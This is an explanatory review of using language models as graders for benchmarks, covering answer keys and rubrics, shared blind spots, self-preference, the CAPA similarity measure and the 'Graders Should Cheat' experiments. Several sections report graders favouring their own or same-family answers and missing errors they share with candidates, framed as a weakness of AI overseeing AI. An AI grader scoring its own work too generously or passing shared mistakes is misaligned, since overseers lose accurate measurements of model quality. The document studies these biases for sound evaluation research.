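# Graders that know the answer: shared blind spots, self-preference and unfair comparisons between AI models

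## What a grader is told, and three kinds of error to keep apart

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare language models. If every question is multiple choice, a few lines of code can grade the answers. But much of what people want from a language model, such as a proof, medical advice or even a one-line fact, can be worded correctly in many ways, and code that looks for an exact match will mark some correct answers wrong. People can grade these answers well, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a second language model as the grader.

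The model that answers the questions is the candidate, and the model that scores the answers is the grader. Benchmark builders often give the grader help that the candidate does not get, such as the correct answer or a marking scheme. *Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) calls this help privileged information. Even with it, a grader might overlook mistakes it would make itself or score its own answers too generously, and the answer or marking scheme it was given might be wrong.

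To grade an answer, a script combines the question, the candidate's answer and instructions into a prompt, sends it to the grader and reads the verdict from the reply. In the simplest setup, the grader scores one answer at a time. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the grader labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 7 for olympiad proofs, where a 6 means a sound core argument with minor errors or small gaps.

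Alternatively, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This can reveal differences too small to show up in separate scores, but the order of the answers can change the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times.

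The grader can also use a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer meets or fails. The grader prompt for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, gives the grader one criterion at a time. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces this prompt, which instructs the grader to decide only whether the answer meets the criterion, not whether the answer is good. Some criteria describe faults, so a good answer should not meet them.

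### One sum, graded twice

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which Benjamin buys five copies of a science-fiction novel at $20 each, three copies of a history book at $30 each and two copies of a philosophy book at $45 each. These cost $100, $90 and $90, so he pays $280 in total. One candidate answered $115 and the other answered $295.

GPT-4, grading without an answer key, marked $295 as correct. It calculated the three parts correctly but wrote that they added up to $295. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question on its own, it answered $280.

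If the grader's prompt also includes the reference answer, $280, the grader can fail both candidates without adding anything, because neither 115 nor 295 is 280. The main attraction of an answer key is that the grader only has to compare answers. Without one, it must solve the problem or at least check someone else's solution, and its marking can be no more reliable than its solving or checking. Zhou and colleagues make this advantage central to their case for privileged information, since it would let a weaker model mark a stronger one.

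Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than solving the problem, but it still takes judgement. The grader has to accept a fraction in place of an equivalent decimal and decide how much of an answer is enough. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested graders that had the reference answers to a set of trivia questions. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the incomplete ones, such as one that listed the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without the remaining numerals.

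The comparison also assumes that there is one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference helped graders on single-answer questions but misled them on news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable. Showing the grader the original article made its complaints about a summary more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Instructions also make a difference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that earlier prompts, which supplied a reference with little guidance on how to use it, brought only modest improvements.

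### Who sees what

The help that a grader gets comes in several forms, and benchmarks combine them freely.

- The final answer alone. On *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, OpenAI's o3-mini compares each candidate's answer with the stored one.
- A worked solution. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the integral of ln(x), where the grader gets the result together with the integration by parts that leads to it. A final answer and a worked solution both count as an answer key.
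- A rubric, as in HealthBench.
- Guidelines for the particular question, which are looser than a key. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples has the grader check that an omelette recipe mentions a splash of cold water. In the olympiad scheme, a candidate earns the single point for partial progress only if the guidelines name that progress.
- Background material, such as search results, a written description of an image, or earlier human ratings of other models' answers.
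- The name of the model that wrote the answer.

Unlike the other things a grader is told, the author's name has no bearing on whether an answer is right, but it still affects scores. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who had written the text, and that false labels could reverse a ranking. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the most common pattern was for graders to score a text higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's. A benchmark that leaves names out avoids this problem, although a grader might still react to the style of a text.

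The candidate gets much less information than the grader. On *Humanity's Last Exam* it receives the question and an instruction to give its reasoning and then a final answer. In Thakur and colleagues' experiments it received the question and five solved examples of other questions. This imbalance seems fair when the grader has an answer key, since the question already determines what the answer should be. Its fairness is more doubtful when the grader has a rubric, because a rubric can reward something the question never asked for.

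### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose a candidate says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A grader that has no answer key and would also have said Sydney marks the answer correct. This is a shared blind spot, an error the grader misses because it would make the same one. The grader would accept Sydney whichever model wrote it, and would mark down a better model that said Canberra. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), graders that marked by their own answers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones.

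Self-preference does depend on authorship. Suppose a grader compares ten pairs of summaries, each containing one of its own and one by another writer that careful readers rate as equally good. If it picks its own nine times, it is scoring its own work higher than the quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards models from the same developer or model line. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference by comparing graders' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data, so they left the question undecided.

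Unlike these two errors, misuse of the information requires an answer key. It can happen in two ways. The key may be wrong. If it lists Sydney and the candidate correctly answers Canberra, a grader that follows its prompt will mark the answer wrong. The grader may also disregard a correct key.

Answer keys do contain errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They confirmed 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The repairs cover faulty questions as well as faulty answers, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong keys. On the items where the question or the key had been wrong, eight leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the repair, so they had probably been losing marks for right answers.

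To test whether graders ignore the key, Thakur and colleagues submitted the reference answers word for word, as if a candidate had written them. Some graders still marked a number of them wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provoked the same failure by replacing the true answer in the key with a false one. Graders then often rejected answers that matched the altered key exactly. Whether such a rejection is a fault depends on what the grading is for, since a grader that overrules a false key breaks its instructions but may get the facts right.

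### Why one observation fits two explanations

If a model wrongly answers Sydney and then passes that answer as the grader, the cause may be favouritism or a shared blind spot. A grader that would answer Sydney itself should pass that answer from any candidate. Because both explanations predict that the model will pass its own wrong answer, counting how often this happens can't distinguish them, however many cases are counted.

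Comparing the grader's preference for its own mistake with its preference for another model's can help isolate self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the grader's own answer was inferior and measured how strongly it preferred that answer to the better one. Then they swapped in an inferior answer to the same question from a third model and measured again. If the grader prefers its own wrong answer with a probability of 70% and the third model's with 65%, only the 5-point difference can be self-preference, because the rest would have happened whoever wrote the answer. When they applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, the grader's general uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

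Even the remaining 5 points may not depend entirely on who wrote the answer. The control requires the other model's answer to be wrong, but it doesn't have to be the same wrong answer. If the other model said Melbourne, a grader inclined towards Sydney could reject that answer regardless of who wrote it. The cleanest comparison would use another model that also said Sydney.

### Counting the errors

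If a candidate gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, a grader might pass five of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. Its false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers it marks as right, is then one in four, or 25%. Its false-fail rate, the share of right answers it marks as wrong, is one in six, or about 17%. The two mistakes cancel, so the grader reports the true score of six out of ten.

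A second grader passes all six right answers and two of the four wrong ones, which gives it a false-fail rate of zero, a false-pass rate of 50% and a reported score of eight. This grader is more lenient than the first. Leniency means being equally generous to all candidates, and it need not change their ranking. A weaker candidate with four right answers and six wrong ones would get seven from this grader, so the gap would shrink from two points to one but the order would stay the same. If the grader instead passed all six of the weaker candidate's wrong answers and only half of the stronger candidate's, the weaker candidate would win by ten to eight. Self-preference therefore means favour beyond a grader's general leniency.

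Published figures often use a different denominator. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, reports that its grader wrongly passed 0.9% and wrongly failed 10.8% of all GPT-4o's answers. Human raters judged 72% of the answers right and 28% wrong, so the false-pass rate is about 3% of the wrong answers and the false-fail rate is 15% of the right ones. This grader is strict and would report an accuracy of 62% where the human raters found 72%. Such strictness can come from the reference answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading by reference answers produced 5 false passes and 66 false fails among 624 answers, mostly where the references were incomplete.

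A grader that has the answer key can still be lenient. Thakur and colleagues measured leniency by assuming that a grader reaches the right verdict with probability P and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability L. The false-pass rate is then (1 − P) × L, and the false-fail rate is (1 − P) × (1 − L). For GPT-4 Turbo, they estimated P at 0.87 and L at 0.69, which gives a false-pass rate of about 9% and a false-fail rate of about 4%. For Meta's older Llama-2 70B, the estimates were 0.66 and 0.99, which imply that it would pass about a third of wrong answers, even with the right answer in front of it, and fail almost no right ones.

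### The first keys, written by the grader

Zheng and colleagues proposed "reference-guided grading" in the same 2023 paper to prevent mistakes like the one about Benjamin's books. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions, ten of them in mathematics. In a test on ten mathematics questions, they had GPT-4 compare the answers of two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, in both orders, for a total of 20 verdicts. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20 with the ordinary prompt, 6 times with a prompt that told it to solve the problem first, and 3 times with a reference answer.

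The numbers are tiny and come from a model that is long out of date, and two orderings of one pair are hardly independent trials. The count also leaves out right answers that GPT-4 may have marked wrong. The result matters mainly because it started a practice.

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers itself. The researchers had it answer each question alone, then pasted that answer into the grading prompt as the key. The key helped even though GPT-4 could have produced everything in it unaided, apparently because GPT-4 had written it before seeing the candidates' work. The prompt that said "solve it first" left that work in view. For example, when asked on its own how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, GPT-4 correctly answered 19. When grading with that prompt, it copied the working of a candidate that had miscounted 20 and marked the candidate that answered 19 as wrong.

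A self-written key can therefore keep a grader from being misled on a question it would otherwise get right. It doesn't help with a true shared blind spot, because a grader that would wrongly answer "Sydney" writes the same error into the key. *No Free Labels* (2025) cites a finding by the company Inflection AI that many of MT-Bench's model-written reference answers were incorrect. *Do Before You Judge* (2025), which revived the method, found a similar problem when a grader confident in its own wrong answer used it to penalise answers that may have been right. The paper recommends using self-written keys mainly with graders that already answer accurately in the relevant field, although those graders need a key least.

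## Graders without an answer key: do they reward models that make the same mistakes?

How much shared blind spots distort a benchmark depends on how often models make the same mistakes, and on whether some candidates share more mistakes with the grader than others do. Popular leaderboards exclude the grader from the ranking so that it cannot favour its own answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a grader also gives higher scores to other models whose mistakes resemble its own.

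### Measuring shared mistakes

Two good models agree mostly because both are usually right, so counting how often they agree doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and both fail on the same 12. Each also fails alone on 8, which leaves 72 that both get right. They are both right or both wrong on 84 questions, so the observed agreement is 0.84. Two equally accurate models with unrelated mistakes would both be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so the expected agreement is 0.68.

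Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here the value is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the two models fail independently, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

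For grading, this measure has a flaw. It counts the 12 joint failures as agreement even if the two models gave different wrong answers, and a grader has no reason to pass a wrong answer that differs from its own. Goel and colleagues therefore built a new measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which counts agreement only when the answers themselves match. It also uses the probabilities that a model assigns to all the options, instead of just its top choice. The overall formula stays the same, but both terms change:

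observed agreement = the average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), summed over the options o

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1)

In the first line, p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The sum is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. In the second line, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. This line describes two unrelated models whose wrong guesses are spread evenly over the wrong options.

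When the probabilities are unavailable, CAPA assigns a probability of 1 to each model's chosen answer. If the 100 questions above have ten options each, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/9, or about 0.644. CAPA is then 0.55 if the two models gave the same wrong answer in all 12 joint failures, 0.38 if they did so in six, and 0.21 if they never did. The last value is above zero because the models are both right on 72 questions, more than the 64 expected by chance. A positive CAPA therefore doesn't prove that two models share any wrong answers.

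Using the models' probabilities helps CAPA less than one might hope. In an example from the paper, two nearly identical models split their probability 49 to 51 and 51 to 49 between two options, so a measure based only on top choices counts them as disagreeing. Another pair, at 99 to 1 and 51 to 49, has the same top choice but very different confidence. CAPA's observed agreement is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.51 for the second, so it is still not higher for the more similar pair.

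### Nine graders and 39 candidates

The experiment used MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Goel and colleagues had a language model pick out the questions that make sense without their options, which left 8,707. Each candidate answered these twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the candidate's accuracy and its CAPA with each grader. The graders saw each question and the free-text answer, but no key and no options. They replied "1" for correct or "0" for incorrect, without giving reasons, and a candidate's score was the share of its answers that received a 1.

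The nine graders were open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral's Ministral lines. The 39 candidates ranged in size from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. No grader scored itself, so self-preference in the strict sense did not affect the scores.

Graders gave higher scores to candidates that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because better candidates give more right answers and also resemble a capable grader more. To remove the effect of accuracy, the researchers computed partial correlations, which compare only the parts of score and similarity that accuracy doesn't predict. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B. All nine were statistically significant, but they are imprecise because each grader had only 38 or 39 candidates. The 95% interval for the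 lowest one runs from 0.03 to 0.60.

In a regression from the same paper, if two candidates were equally accurate, the one whose CAPA with Qwen2.5-72B was 0.1 higher scored about 5 percentage points more from that grader. With Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker grader, the difference was over 11 points.

Differences like these can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B was right more often, 51% of the time compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

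The reversal may be smaller than it looks, because those accuracies come from a different kind of test. The candidates picked their multiple-choice options without writing out reasoning, but they reasoned step by step before giving their free-text answers. Most did 5 to 10% worse on the free-text version, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models were exceptions and did particularly well. Qwen2.5-7B may therefore have made up some of its 10-point deficit by actually answering better.

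The partial correlations have the same weakness. If multiple-choice accuracy understates how good some candidates' free-text answers were, the unmeasured quality can be mistaken for similarity bias, and five of the nine graders belong to the two families that gained. This explains less easily why the Llama and Ministral graders also showed the effect. Goel and colleagues also point out that their correlation does not establish a cause. To establish one, someone would have to make a model less similar to the grader without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do.

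### The same graders with the answers marked

To check how many of the free-text answers were right, the researchers used five of the nine models that had graded without a key (Gemma-2-27B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B). This time they showed the models all the original options, with the correct one marked, and instructed them to fail any answer that did not match the correct option or that came closer to a wrong one. They treated the majority verdict as the truth.

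Against this standard, most of the graders without an answer key ranked strong candidates above weak ones, but they consistently passed too many wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B was lenient to all candidates. Qwen2.5-72B was good at catching weak candidates' wrong answers but passed more wrong answers as candidates got stronger. Goel and colleagues interpret this as similarity bias, since stronger candidates are also more similar to Qwen2.5-72B. But the reason may instead be that stronger candidates make more convincing mistakes, which would fool even a grader that doesn't make the same ones.

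The comparison is good evidence that an answer key helps. The five models that graded with the key also graded without it, so the false passes can't be explained by a weaker set of models. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the key, because the five models also saw the wrong options and decided by majority when they had it. It also can't show the mistakes they made with the key, because their majority verdict was treated as correct.

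It also leaves open whether the key removed the bias towards similar models, because the researchers did not check whether scores given with the key still correlated with CAPA. Suppose that a grader without a key passes 40% of the wrong answers from a similar candidate and 20% of those from a dissimilar one, and that a key cuts these rates to 8% and 4%. The grader is now far more accurate and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4, but the grader still passes the similar candidate's wrong answers twice as often as the dissimilar one's. A key might also close the gap entirely.

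The scores used as ground truth could themselves be somewhat biased. Three of the five graders with the answer key were Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2 models, and instruction-trained models from those same families did unusually well on the free-text version. Those models may be more skilled, or the graders may have somewhat favored their own families despite having the key.

### How often models share a wrong answer

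CAPA mixes shared mistakes with shared successes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It covered over 350 models, most of them from two public leaderboards. On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

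Some pairs gave the same wrong answer far more often than average. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99% of the time.

The same paper's finding that graders overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones comes from a simulation that used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for all the others. Suppose a grader is right on 80 of 100 questions and a candidate is right on 60. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15, and they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15. The grader passes 55 + 9 = 64 of the candidate's answers, four too many. A perfect candidate would score only 80, because the grader would fail it on the 20 questions the grader gets wrong. The gap between the two candidates therefore shrinks from 40 points to 16. Several graders overrated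 weaker models from their own developer by an especially large amount. This preference doesn't require the grader to recognize an answer's style or author.

The simulation probably overstates the problem for real graders. Its models never saw each other's answers, but a grader that reads a candidate's reasoning can switch to a different answer, whether right or wrong.

### Do errors converge as models improve?

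Both 2025 papers report that better models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its band from other developers. This average rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. It rose in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, and more steeply among instruction-trained models, perhaps because they learn from similar instruction data. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so question difficulty does not explain the rise.

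*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that models agree more often on wrong answers when they are more accurate or share a developer, but which factor mattered more depended on the dataset. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with 2.2 points for a shared developer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increases were about 1.4 points for accuracy and 6.6 for a shared developer.

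One of several reasons to be careful with the claim is that it depends on the measure. When Goel and colleagues compared the models' probabilities using Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the trend was flat. The flat trend is awkward for the claim because this distance doesn't correct for accuracy, so accurate models should look more alike on it anyway.

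Wrong answer keys could also make models seem to converge when they don't. If 5 of 100 keys are wrong, two models that answer those five questions correctly will seem to share five mistakes. Those five would be an eighth of the errors of a model with 40 recorded errors, but half the errors of a model with 10. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on estimation questions, where an audit flagged 5.5% of the keys as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the average shared error by only 5.3%, so faulty keys were not its main cause there. But these were small models that made many real errors, and the problem should be worst for the strongest models.

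Both CAPA and the one-in-three chance rate assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, but some are more tempting than others. If 70% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option and the rest divide evenly between the other two, any two of them will match about 54% of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated the chance of a match on each question from how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer. After this correction, models whose replies to unrelated open-ended prompts were more similar in structure still chose the same wrong answers more often on all ten benchmarks, although the average correlation was a modest 0.22.

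For a grader without a key, the correction changes less than it seems to. The grader will accept a wrong answer that every model is prone to give, whatever the reason. The correction does affect the remedy, because replacing the grader won't help with a mistake that nearly all models make.

Two models may wrongly pass the same answers without wrongly failing the same ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that a single agreement figure such as CAPA pools these two kinds of error, and that the same figure can result from very different correlations between errors.

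Models can share many mistakes and still often give different answers, so two newer results that seem to conflict are compatible. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even the leading models in its sample gave different answers to 16 to 38% of MMLU-Pro questions. The two models in the example above, with an error consistency of 0.5, would differ on a similar share, between 16 and 28 of their 100 questions. Neither study follows models as they improve, so the evidence for convergence still comes mainly from the two papers from 2025, whose models are now well behind the best.

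### Does a grader from another family help?

Tests from late 2026 suggest that choosing a grader from a different developer does little to prevent shared mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a grader from the Gemma family and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of grader, and switching to each vendor's higher-tier models didn't eliminate them.

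Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a less related grader can disappoint. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims and looked at how often two models both accepted a false one. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

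The first term is what chance alone would produce, and pairing models from different families can reduce only the second. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because two of the families each consisted of a single, less accurate model.

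The formula also shows that lowering the grader's own error rate can help more than making its errors less correlated with the candidate's. If a candidate and a grader each accept 20% of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering the grader's error rate to 5%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.1%. Judging ready-made claims is simpler than grading another model's written answer, where Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated. Even so, by this arithmetic, giving the grader a good answer key should help more than choosing a less similar grader, unless the errors that remain with the key are much more correlated than those it removes.

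## Graders given worked solutions: the "Graders Should Cheat" experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a weak model with a good answer key can grade a stronger one. They used five models from 2024: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are all obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the experiments are still the main argument for asymmetric grading.

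### A borrowed term

The term "privileged information" comes from Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory. Vapnik first called it "hidden information" in a 2006 afterword to a 1982 book, and *A new learning paradigm* (2009) introduced the current name. The idea grew out of the question of why human students need far fewer examples than learning machines do. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) point to the explanations that a teacher gives along with the examples.

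One of their cases is a program that learns to recognise cancer in biopsy images. Ordinary training uses pairs (x, y), an image and its diagnosis. This program trains on triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is a pathologist's written report on the image. There is no time for a report during surgery, so the trained program has to make its diagnosis from x alone.

Zhou and colleagues use the term differently from Vapnik, whose learner has the extra information during training but not at the test. Their grader doesn't learn anything and has the information when it gives a verdict, so Vapnik's mathematical results about faster learning don't carry over to graders.

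In *Gained In Translation* (2026), Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues trained a small model to reason in 18 languages, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Because GPT-4o-mini might know some of these languages poorly, it only had to pick which of two answers was closer in meaning to an English reference. The model averaged 61.9% accuracy, compared with 57.8% when trained without the grader, but it did slightly worse on the two non-mathematical tests.

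### RewardBench: guidelines instead of solutions

RewardBench tests graders rather than candidates. Each of its 2,985 prompts comes with two answers, and the grader must pick the one that people preferred. For ten subsets of chat and safety prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro read 20 rated answers per subset and wrote guidelines from them. For the remaining categories (harder chat prompts and reasoning), the researchers wrote one guideline by hand.

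With these guidelines, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 88.1% to 94.4%. That would have moved it from 35th to third on the February 2025 leaderboard, among models trained specifically to predict preferences. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 82.1% to 88.0%, about the same as Pro without them. Both gained most on the harder chat prompts, where Flash rose from 63.5% to 77.2%.

These are large gains from help that is easy to produce, but they aren't evidence about worked solutions, because the graders didn't get any. The guidelines may also have shown the graders what scores well on this particular benchmark. Gemini distilled most of them from rated answers and then applied them to every prompt in the subset, apparently including the prompts those answers came from. The researchers inspected the guidelines and judged them general enough, but the one they print for a chat subset is about inventing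 a language with alphanumeric words, which seems unlikely to help with most chat prompts.

### Vibe-Eval: which kind of help matters

Vibe-Eval has 269 questions about images, 100 of them classed as hard. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo each answered all 269, and about five crowd workers rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating served as the standard. The graders compared each pair eight times, alternating which answer came first.

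The graders could be given the benchmark's reference answers, written by human experts; descriptions of the images, which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote and the researchers corrected by hand; and guidelines that put correctness ahead of length. The figures below are Spearman correlations with the average human rating, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

| Help given to the grader | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
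|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Guidelines | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Image description | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Image description and guidelines | 0.357 | 0.385 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and image description | 0.508 | 0.582 |
| Reference answer and guidelines | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reference answer. Guidelines alone barely helped Flash and helped Pro only a little, although the paper's discussion of its limitations calls their effect substantial.

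An individual human rater correlated with the average at 0.55, and both graders exceeded this when they had all three kinds of help. The comparison somewhat favors the graders, since they had eight tries at each pair and a person had one. The crowd workers also saw the reference answers, so a wrong reference could mislead the grader and the raters in the same direction, which would look like good agreement.

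Another problem is that Zhou and colleagues describe the origin of the guidelines in two ways. In one passage, the guidelines were written explicitly to focus on correctness. In another, a language model distils them from the human ratings of each question. If so, the grader would have been given a summary of the same ratings used to check it. Pro's result doesn't depend on the guidelines, because it reached 0.571 with the reference answer alone. Flash surpassed the human raters only in the two setups that combined a reference answer with guidelines, so the problem could affect its result.

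### Olympiad problems and full solutions

The direct test of the argument used 148 olympiad problems from the MathOdyssey collection, each with a human-written solution. GPT-4 Turbo had given the right final answer to only about 10% of them. When nearly every answer is wrong, it is hard to judge which model is better by counting correct ones. The researchers therefore had graders compare pairs of attempts, so that the better of two failed attempts could win.

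To check the graders, human experts compared 136 pairs of attempts, each with one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one from Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o. The full solution raised every grader's correlation with the experts, by 0.18 for GPT-4o, 0.28 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.32 for Flash, 0.36 for Gemma 2 27B and 0.37 for Claude. Claude reached the highest correlation, 0.71, which implies about 0.34 without the solution.

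The researchers also wrote a program that checks only the final answer. It picks the attempt with the right answer if there is exactly one, and otherwise declares a tie. The program has privileged information too, the correct answer, but it can't read the reasoning. It scored 0.60, which is 0.26 higher than Claude without the worked solution. Claude with the solution scored 0.37 higher than Claude without it, so much of the benefit on these problems could have come from knowing the final answer. The worked solution matters for the pairs that the program calls a tie.

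The published paper reports that all five graders beat the program when they had the solutions, but the February 2025 preprint reports this only for the top three. Both versions give the same gains for the five graders, so the data probably didn't change, and the narrower claim is safer.

Even Claude's lead over the program is less certain than it looks. With 136 independent pairs, the 95% interval is very roughly 0.61 to 0.79 for a correlation of 0.71, and 0.47 to 0.70 for one of 0.60. Both graded the same pairs, so the difference between them can probably be estimated more precisely than these intervals suggest, but checking this would require the individual verdicts. The paper also describes 0.71 as approaching the quality of human experts without reporting how well the experts agreed with one another.

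### How far a key can make up for a weaker grader

The best evidence for the central claim is that the two lightest graders, Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were clearly better at grading these problems when given the solutions than all five graders that lacked them, including the strongest model.

Help doesn't always let a weaker grader match a stronger one working without it. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. Without any help, OpenAI's o3 was off by 1.68 points on average, and GPT-4o by 3.00. GPT-4o improved most with a marking scheme alone, but its error was still 1.83, worse than o3's without help. DeepSeek-R1 did overtake the unaided o3, as a marking scheme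 cut its error from 2.84 to 1.30.

In the same experiment, the reference solution alone helped DeepSeek-R1 little, taking it only from 2.84 to 2.74. This is probably because a proof can take a different route from the reference, which leaves the grader little to compare it with. A marking scheme also specifies how much partial progress is worth, which graders without help judged poorly. With neither solution nor scheme, o3 overscored the poorest proofs by 1.7 points on average.

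While Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of grader mattered much more than the help it got, Kumar and colleagues conclude the opposite. They checked claims against source documents, using three graders whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. The best grader without the source reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, and the worst grader with it reached 0.775. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items a grader flags and the share of sound ones it leaves alone.)

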